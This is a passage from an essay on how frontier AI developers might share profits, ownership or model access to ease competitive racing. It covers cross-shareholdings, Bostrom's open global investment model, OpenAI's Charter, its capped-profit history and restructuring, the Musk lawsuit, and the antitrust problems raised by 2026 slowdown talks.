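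Owning part of a rival can also weaken ordinary competition. Suppose a developer can cut its price and take a customer from a rival, gaining $10 of profit while the rival loses $10. If the developer owns 20% of the rival, it loses $2 on its shares and gains only $8 overall. An investor that owned equal stakes in both companies would gain nothing from the price cut. Shared ownership therefore makes price cuts less rewarding as well as racing, and customers would pay higher prices.

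### Who already owns whom

Large technology companies already own substantial stakes in their AI competitors. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company (about $161 billion) and Google held 13.4% (about $147 billion). Amazon also holds notes convertible into more shares, up to 23.6% of the company, although a separate limit prevents it from converting them all now.

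Microsoft has invested in two rival AI developers. It owns 27% of OpenAI, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), and it joined Google, Nvidia and several chip companies in buying $26 billion of stock when Anthropic went public.

Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls such investments hedges on the buyers' own AI work. Companies have thus already bought the same insurance that an advance agreement would offer. But it protects only the buyer. Google will gain if Anthropic wins, while Anthropic will get nothing if Google does. By Tan's algebra, a one-way stake of 13.4% would raise the value at which going first becomes worthwhile from 1.25 to only 1.44.

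These investments have probably sped up the race, because Amazon and Google paid for most of their shares with new money. Together they have put about $51 billion into Anthropic, which spends heavily on computing power, and they still sell their own models. Developers could get the insurance without adding money to the race by exchanging existing shares with each other.

The stakes have not given Amazon and Google ordinary control either, because their shares carry no votes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that a company owned by Anthropic's founders was expected to hold 50.1% of the voting power. Amazon and Google can receive dividends and sell at a profit, but they cannot vote to slow a training run or release a model. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) adds that the shares would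 carry ordinary votes for whoever bought them from Amazon or Google.

Investors can have influence without votes, though. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can see some of its prices. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own computing needs first and use what they learned to compete with it. Lina Khan, who opened a US government inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes created deep conflicts of interest. Besides higher prices, her concern is that a company supplying a rival's chips could hold that rival back.

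### Selling shares to the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes much wider ownership. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence under government rules while selling shares to people, pension funds and governments around the world. Foreign rivals could also buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% of a company for any one country. Backers of a competing project who held these shares would then have something to lose if that project sabotaged the leader or caused a disaster.

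Bostrom separates profits from votes by creating several classes of shares. In his example, anyone can buy shares with one vote, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes are reserved for certain buyers, such as founders or citizens of countries that accept common AI rules. A founder with 1,000 of the 1,000-vote shares would have as many votes as an investor with a million one-vote shares. Wide ownership would therefore spread the profits, but power would depend on who held the shares with extra votes.

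Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare his model with a project owned by the US government. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. It would be 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, because 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it.

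The comparison favours open investment only slightly, and it depends on the assumption that an AI company's owners would resemble existing shareholders. People without savings could not buy shares. Founders and early investors would also keep very large gains, even if their work had increased the danger. Governments could redistribute some of the money, since Bostrom's model rules out confiscatory taxes but allows ordinary ones. Charities and public funds could buy shares for people who cannot afford them.

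The model's effect on a race depends on whether rivals mainly fear missing the profits or losing access to the technology. A foreign government might earn excellent returns on an American company and still lose access to its technology during a conflict. Bostrom accepts that the chance to invest would not persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects today. He thinks it might make them hurry less, and might have more effect if everyone believed that racing was extremely dangerous.

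Bostrom leaves open whether it would be better to have one leading company or several. To produce a single leader, governments might help one company buy its competitors or deny those competitors advanced chips. That company would then have no domestic rivals to race against, but the people who controlled its votes would have extraordinary power. With several companies, power would be less concentrated, but each would have less freedom to slow down.

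### Access: letting rivals use unreleased models

A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency would have developers share technology during the race. Once a developer let its own researchers use a new model, it would have to let researchers at rival developers use it too, long before the model earned any profit. The rival researchers could send the model tasks and get answers, but they would not receive its weights.

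The proposal targets the loop in which a better model helps build the next one. Suppose Anthropic's best model is excellent at programming and Google DeepMind's is excellent at science. Today Anthropic could use its own model to write the software and run the experiments needed to overtake DeepMind in science. Under the proposal, DeepMind could also use Anthropic's model for programming. If DeepMind had better scientific data, which it would not have to share, it could use Anthropic's model to build the better science model.

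A developer would therefore gain less from automating AI research, because its rivals would share the rewards. Each developer would have a reason to let another pay for the best programming model and to spend its own money on data, chips or specialised products. The aim is for the whole industry to invest less in the technology most likely to produce a sudden lead.

Companies see this technology as essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. Sharing internal models would weaken that reason to hurry, but developers would still want to build and sell programming models because they bring in large revenues.

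Lower investment might not slow progress much. In the economists' model discussed with Sematech, sharing all research cut companies' spending far more than it cut their progress. Internal model transparency could even speed up the industry at first, because developers that had fallen behind would gain the leader's tools. With more developers competing seriously, the race would also be harder to slow by agreement later.

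The companies' recent behaviour shows that they would choose something very different from this. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models after OpenAI's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic was protecting a commercial product that other customers could buy. It would have more reason to protect an unreleased model that gave its own researchers an advantage.

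The two companies have also shared access for a narrower purpose, temporarily letting each other test less-restricted versions of some models for safety problems, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. The arrangement did not include GPT-5. It suggests that developers can cooperate when access is brief and serves safety, but it offers little evidence on whether they would help rivals build better models.

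### Secrecy, security and misuse

Under a sharing rule, developers would look for ways to keep their advantage. A developer could give outsiders a slower or weaker version of a model, or charge so much that rivals rarely used it. It could also limit its best model to a handful of employees and claim that the model was not yet in internal use. An inspector would have to compare the model employees used with the one rivals received, including its speed, its tools and the computing power available to each user.

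The proposal's supporters reply that this is easier than inspecting every data centre and research project. That is probably true for a model that thousands of employees use, but much less likely to be true for one that a small team keeps to itself. Developers might also become more secretive about data and training methods, since they could still keep those advantages.

Access gives away information even when the weights stay private. Rivals could train their own models on the model's answers, and its abilities might show them which research direction had worked. Evidence of a breakthrough could also help them raise money. A spy at any participating company might pass the same information to a foreign developer.

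Unreleased models may also lack the safeguards that developers add before release. An internal model might fully answer a biology question that a public model refuses. Developers could use automated monitors to block dangerous requests and limit access to approved researchers. But each additional company would increase the number of people who could misuse the model or have their accounts stolen. Sharing access could also make the models safer, because outside researchers could find problems that the developer had missed.

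Supporters propose making internal model transparency a legal requirement for American developers, so that the leading developer wouldn't have to agree to it. But a domestic law would let Chinese companies keep their models private while American companies lost some of their lead. Supporters think China might accept an international version, because companies that are behind gain the most from sharing.

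This design would do the most of the three to equalise technical ability among the developers. It would also give them all access to the most powerful systems at the same time, while everyone else waited for public release. Power would become more concentrated in the group unless independent evaluators, public bodies or new competitors also received access.

### What happens after someone wins

A decisive winner would have different ways to break each agreement:

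| | Profits | Ownership | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| When sharing begins | When profits become extremely large | When the shares change hands | When a developer first uses a model internally |
| How the winner could cheat | Refuse to pay | Move profits to another company or dilute the shares | Cut off access or provide a weaker model |
| What others keep if it does | Only a legal claim | Their shares and past dividends | What they have already learned and built |

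The Windfall Clause is weakest here because the winner holds all the money when the first large payment falls due. If the winner refuses to pay, the distributor must persuade a court to take money the distributor has never held.

Shares are stronger because they change hands while the companies are still ordinary businesses. The winner does not have to do anything for the shares to rise in value, and owners who doubt it will treat them fairly can sell early. If pension funds, governments and millions of savers own shares, many influential people will object to any attempt to cheat shareholders. Bostrom also argues that ordinary property rights may be more reliable than a new institution, because the laws and norms that protect them are well established.

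Shareholders would still depend on courts to stop executives from selling valuable technology cheaply to another company they owned, or from reinvesting profits without ever paying dividends. A government could also seize the company, so Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving several countries electronic keys. For example, nine countries might each send a regular signal, and the data centres would shut down if fewer than four arrived. Six countries would then have to act together to stop the company.

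Rival developers could hold similar keys, but they would have a commercial reason to abuse them. The winner might also build new data centres that did not respond to the signals, so the keys would work only while inspectors could find all its large computing sites.

Access is the easiest benefit to withdraw, because a developer can close a rival's account within minutes, long before a court could act. But a rival that has used the model for a year keeps the software it wrote and the models it trained. Sharing every generation as it appears is therefore safer than promising to share only the decisive one. As in Stafford and Trager's bargain, regular transfers keep the others close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. They lose that ability if the final model improves itself so quickly that a rival a few weeks behind can't catch up.

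### Paying before the outcome is known

Developers could reduce the temptation to cheat by putting something valuable in escrow, where an independent party holds it and releases it under agreed conditions. Cash would not cover much of the promised payments. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power. Depositing all $131 billion would cover about three months of the payments in the 2060 example.

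Shares suit escrow better because their value grows with the company. When Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 10% of its shares would have been worth $150 billion, and they would be worth far more if it later earned a windfall. A trust could hold the shares from the day the agreement is signed and distribute the dividends to recipients named in advance. To break the agreement, the winner would then have to take the shares back from the trust rather than just refuse to hand them over.

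The drawback is that the company would give up real value even if no windfall came. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest bonds that turn into shares only after profits reach an agreed level. Developers could also create shares that pay nothing until ordinary shareholders have received a very large amount. Either would cost existing investors much less today and would give the trust a recognised claim on the company from the start. A court would still have to enforce that claim, but the company would find it harder to deny having made the promise.

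The trust's votes should be limited to blocking unfair transfers and changes to the sharing terms, which would protect the money without giving the trust control of the business. Without any votes, it could not stop executives from moving profits elsewhere, but a large ordinary vote in several competing developers could make it a powerful common owner with an interest in keeping their prices high.

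Escrow is a riskier way to guarantee access. An independent party could keep a copy of each developer's weights and release them to the others if that developer cut off access. But the copies would be a target for thieves, and the latest one might be months behind the leader's newest model. Rivals would also need enough chips to run the copy. A developer that expected to win could delay its next deposit until the old copies no longer mattered, so the contract would have to require a deposit of each new model before any large internal use of it.

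## OpenAI's advance promises and what became of them

OpenAI made several advance promises when it was a small research organisation with little to share. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015, hoping that AGI would benefit everyone. In 2018 OpenAI promised to help a rival that was close to building AGI first. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns and excluded AGI from a licence it gave Microsoft. By 2026 it was one of the leading developers, and keeping such promises meant giving up a lot.

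### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI's promise about rivals appears in its Charter, a one-page statement of principles. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

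In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the laggard leaves the race in return for a supply of discoveries. OpenAI offered to leave the race and help the winner without getting anything in return. That would make the race less intense, but it would also concentrate power, because two leading developers would be working on one system.

No rival signed the Charter, and OpenAI alone judges whether a project is close enough and shares its values. The Charter gained some legal force when OpenAI began raising money from investors and made every investor and employee sign an agreement that its duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake (OpenAI, 2019). An investor would therefore have struggled to sue OpenAI for helping a competitor, but no competitor gained a right to demand help.

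The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, added some protection when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. However, the company must give California 21 days' notice of only four kinds of decision, which don't include changes to the Charter.

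In April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), without repeating the promise to assist a rival. Altman wrote only that OpenAI might need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a rival. The suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in June. Altman had also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, and he did not announce any change to the promise to assist a rival.

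OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic, even after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled. OpenAI could argue that Anthropic is not close enough to AGI or does not share its values, and no outsider has a clear right to overrule that judgment.

### A limit on investors' returns

OpenAI decided in 2019 that it needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than it could raise in donations. It created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which each investor negotiated a maximum return and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so one who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that investment returned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

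OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* justifies the cap as a way to share the benefits of AGI and to reduce the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profit. Reducing that temptation is also the reason for sharing a prize in the race models.

The cap was very high. According to a ruling in Musk's lawsuit, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, investors had to receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in what remained. The ruling also gives the terms of Microsoft's three main investments:

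| Year | Microsoft invested | The most it could receive |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from January 2025 |

OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected later investors to accept lower multiples, and Microsoft's fell from 20 to 6. But the 2023 deal also raised Microsoft's cap every year. If the increases compounded, the $60 billion cap would double in less than four years and reach about $446 billion by January 2035. A cap that grows this fast does little to limit a patient investor's returns, so the promise was already weakening before OpenAI abandoned it.

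The cap was part of a contract, and the nonprofit had the clearest right to enforce it. The public had no contract with anyone. But the nonprofit also controlled the subsidiary, so the same board was responsible for raising money from investors and for defending the public's claim against them.

### What replaced the cap

By February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, Altman was discussing a new structure with Microsoft, partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control. OpenAI later proposed a version of this plan but backed down after the two attorneys general intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

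The final version took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

A simplified comparison shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose that under the cap it would have received everything above $250 billion, and that it now receives 26% of everything:

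| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit therefore does better with its 26% stake than it would have under the cap if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but much worse if OpenAI is enormously successful, which is the outcome the cap was designed for. This comparison somewhat overstates the cap's value to the nonprofit, because the growth in Microsoft's limit would have delayed the nonprofit's share. It also leaves out new share issues, which would shrink the Foundation's 26%.

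The Foundation has a warrant that would restore part of what it gave up. Under the warrant, the Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so if it issued no new shares, its value would have to exceed $5 trillion for the Foundation to receive them. OpenAI calls the extra shares "significant" but gives no number.

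In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, defends the exchange by pointing out that the nonprofit now has major resources before AGI arrives. He also announces a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI's risks. OpenAI also says ordinary shares help it raise money and attract staff. At Musk's trial, according to The Decoder (2026), its lawyers said it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind.

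That last argument shows a weakness in any cap that only one developer adopts. As with the Windfall Clause, investors could choose rivals that had made no such promise. The cap was meant to ease the race among developers, but the race became a reason to remove it.

Critics think the nonprofit sold its claim too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have been more than half the company. Microsoft's 27% was worth about $135 billion, more than the maximum of about $104 billion it could have received from its three main investments at that point, assuming the first 20% increase had taken effect. The new shares could fall in value, but their potential gain had no limit.

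### The conditions set by the attorneys general

California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead on several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, through a special class of shares called Class N.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board.
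- The company must give the Foundation the research, models and staff it reasonably needs for its mission, without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Unlike OpenAI's earlier promises to the public, the last condition's promise of access is backed by a contract. But the access goes to a nonprofit, and rival developers get nothing from the condition.

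California can take disputes to a court in San Francisco, and its agreement with OpenAI ends only if both sides consent in writing. The Foundation's control is less secure, because it lasts only while the Foundation holds the Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. OpenAI must tell California 21 days before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, which gives the attorney general time to go to court but not an automatic veto.

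At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director except the safety committee's chair also sat on the company's board, although OpenAI agreed that within a year a second Foundation director would not. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did use its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

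Selling shares to the public would add to the pressure on the Foundation, because a much larger group of shareholders could then have a financial interest in ending its control of OpenAI. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026). A July commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that many investors would be surprised to learn that a nonprofit still controlled a company that might be worth $1 trillion.

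### What AGI would have meant for Microsoft

Microsoft's first agreement with OpenAI, in 2019, covered only technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that licensing early technology would help pay for building AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit could then decide how to share AGI without a commercial partner already owning rights to it. The restriction would have limited Microsoft's power but left AGI under OpenAI's control.

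*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how OpenAI and Microsoft changed their test for whether AGI had arrived. According to press reports in December 2024, a 2023 agreement said AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft's own profit caps totaled $92 billion before annual increases. Microsoft's rights would therefore have ended at roughly the point where OpenAI could afford to pay it in full, so the test protected Microsoft's investment better than it protected the public.

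The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until the panel verified AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The panel reduced a conflict of interest, since OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying it.

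In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later they rewrote the agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

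Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. That is clearly true of the revenue payments, and the 2032 licence has no stated exception for AGI. Microsoft did not say whether the panel could still end the company's rights to research methods before 2030.

Both companies gained from the change. OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer risked losing its licence because of a declaration of AGI. Only these two companies could enforce the original terms, so once both wanted different terms, nobody could object on the public's behalf. A contract among several AI developers could be revised in the same way unless an outside body had the right to veto changes.

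### Musk's lawsuit and the right to enforce a promise

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued, arguing that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. If so, his gifts might have created a charitable trust, which binds the recipient to use the money for a particular purpose. OpenAI replied that the donations were unconditional.

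In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she considered it "a toss-up" whether a trust existed. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control whether a nonprofit becomes a business.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had no standing, the legal right to bring a case. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in January 2026, in the order published by FindLaw. Before 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, but courts have since allowed people with a special interest in a trust to sue as well. In one case, a court let a donor sue a Los Angeles university for failing to appoint a qualified person to the professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor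 had paid for. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could also sue, even though he had made most of his donations through intermediary funds.

Under this ruling, an attorney general, a trustee, a donor or someone else with a special interest may enforce a charitable trust, but an ordinary member of the public may not. OpenAI's mission defines its nonprofit's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", and Delaware's attorney general legally represents them. A rival hoping to enforce the Charter's promise of assistance would have to show a special interest.

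The judge left it for trial to decide whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. The evidence at trial included Brockman's private notes from November 2017. Shortly after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and that if they changed the structure three months later, "then it was a lie".

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so they never weighed that evidence against OpenAI's defence. The verdict was only advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

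The main time limit was three years, so Musk had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the alleged breach before August 2021. He said OpenAI had changed gradually and he understood what had happened only in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018.

Gradual change makes long-term promises hard to enforce, because the time limit for suing may start to run after an early, modest step, when a lawsuit seems excessive, and expire before the most important step. AI developers could reduce this risk by agreeing to certify their compliance each year, since a false certificate might support a new claim.

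Musk was also a competitor, having founded the AI company xAI. In its defence, OpenAI accused him of trying to hire its staff for a rival business, but the jurors did not need to consider this. Competitors would be the most likely enforcers of an agreement among developers. Their motives would be mixed, but they would have the money and expertise to notice a breach.

### Does a promise last only while someone can enforce it?

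OpenAI's record tests the hypothesis that a promise lasts only while someone with legal standing wants it kept. Besides the three original promises, the test can include the nonprofit's control of the business, because OpenAI tried to end that control.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Whether they wanted it kept | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist a rival close to AGI | No rival; attorneys general to a limited extent | Nobody has tried to enforce it | Not formally withdrawn, but missing from the 2026 principles |
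| Cap investors' returns | The nonprofit and the attorneys general | The nonprofit's board agreed to end it, and the attorneys general did not object | Ended in October 2025 |
| Limit Microsoft's rights after AGI | OpenAI and Microsoft | Both preferred new terms | Largely ended in April 2026 |
| Keep the nonprofit in control | The attorneys general | Both insisted on it | In force |

The same officials reviewed the cap and the nonprofit's control in the same negotiation. They defended control, which survived, but accepted the end of the cap. They may have accepted this partly because they asked whether the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, and a deal can be fair at the current share price and still give up most of an unlikely but enormous windfall. California's agreement relied on the deal being financially fair, and Delaware hired financial advisers to examine the terms.

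The Charter fits the hypothesis less well. Its promise to rivals has remained since 2018, although no rival could enforce it. But OpenAI gives up nothing by publishing the promise until a rival comes close to AGI, so the promise's survival is little evidence of whether OpenAI would keep it. OpenAI has removed other easily made commitments even from its published statements. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company eventually dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement.

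Musk's case shows that standing is not enough either. He had a right to sue and wanted the nonprofit structure kept, but he lost because he sued too late. The evidence therefore best fits a narrower hypothesis, that an expensive promise needs someone who has the right to enforce it, wants to do so and acts in time. Four promises by one company are weak evidence for a general rule, and a company could also keep a promise out of conviction or concern for its reputation.

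In 2023 Anthropic described a different arrangement, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The trustees can use that power without going to court. But under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the protection depended partly on the shareholders it was meant to restrain.

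Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That could move a great deal of money to the public if the company succeeds, but it covers only the founders' own shares and doesn't limit what other investors earn. A general pledge also gives no particular recipient an obvious right to sue. The founders could make the pledge firmer by signing contracts with particular charities or transferring the shares now.

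## The 2026 slowdown talks and antitrust law

OpenAI made its early promises alone. In 2026 the leading AI developers began discussing joint limits on how fast they would develop AI. The talks were not about sharing the winner's gains, but they ran into antitrust problems that would also affect an agreement to share profits, ownership or access.

### From a conditional offer to a lawsuit

In mid-2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the company saw little use in pausing alone, because another developer would take the lead.

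In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive made a fuller proposal on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

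- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei warned that parts of the second step were "legally challenging". He wanted the US government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them, and he thought some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

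*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the main rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk, of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work.

Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan 2026) describes how these statements soon became evidence.

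On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In Buist v. Anthropic, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, recover three times their losses and have the court stop the coordination.

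The plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. A developer that asks for permission and then goes ahead without it can therefore help its opponents in court.

The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed on a course of action, not just that they agreed with an essay. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports Altman's remark more narrowly, as a statement that OpenAI need not wait to address safety, a step any company may take alone. The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that progress slowed, because METR found in October that Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Lehane's confirmation is better evidence of coordination,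 but it does not reveal what the companies discussed. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

### A slower pace, but no shared winnings

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories and reports that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force.

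Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed more specific limits on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and limit how fast developers could use AI to improve AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

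Anthropic promised to wait 14 days, and it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total only 84 days.

OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate,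 but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

Under these proposals, no developer would share its profits, stock or models with a rival. The evaluators would have inside access to each company, but they work for independent organisations. In his September essay, Amodei recommends coordination because it would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The proposal to let rivals use one another's internal models came from outside the companies in these talks.

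A common pace without sharing the gains could also prolong a leader's advantage. If a follower is three months behind and every developer halves its pace, the follower needs six months to reach the leader's current level. The gap in ability stays the same, but the leader has twice as long to use it. Sharing the gains would make such a limit easier for the follower to accept, since it would lose less by staying behind.

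### Why an effective pact is easy to prove

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that slows down by itself does not violate it, because it has made no agreement. If several companies promise one another to slow down, however, they have agreed to limit what they produce, and courts usually condemn such limits under the per se rule.

Felstead applies this law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until it is safe to resume. Felstead distinguishes three versions:

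- If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure, the legal risk is low.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the developers promise one another to stop, a court could treat the scheme as an ordinary agreement to limit output.

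The version of a pact with the least antitrust risk is also the easiest for a developer to abandon. Firm commitments, a duty to notify, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pact work better, but each also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because they can see when a rival stops doing so, but the system that lets them see this would be evidence in court.

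The developers would also struggle to defend a pact on safety grounds. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineering society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that cheap bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided, in the Sherman Act, that competition was good for the public. A defendant therefore can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition is too dangerous for its industry, though it can argue that the agreement improves competition.

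Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow the federal government's decisions. These risks could deter companies from making even a lawful agreement.

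An agreement to share benefits does not have to limit anyone's output. But if its stated purpose is to make winning less attractive, its members would have the same problem as the engineers. They would be telling a court that they had deliberately weakened competition because it was dangerous.

### How the law applies to each kind of sharing

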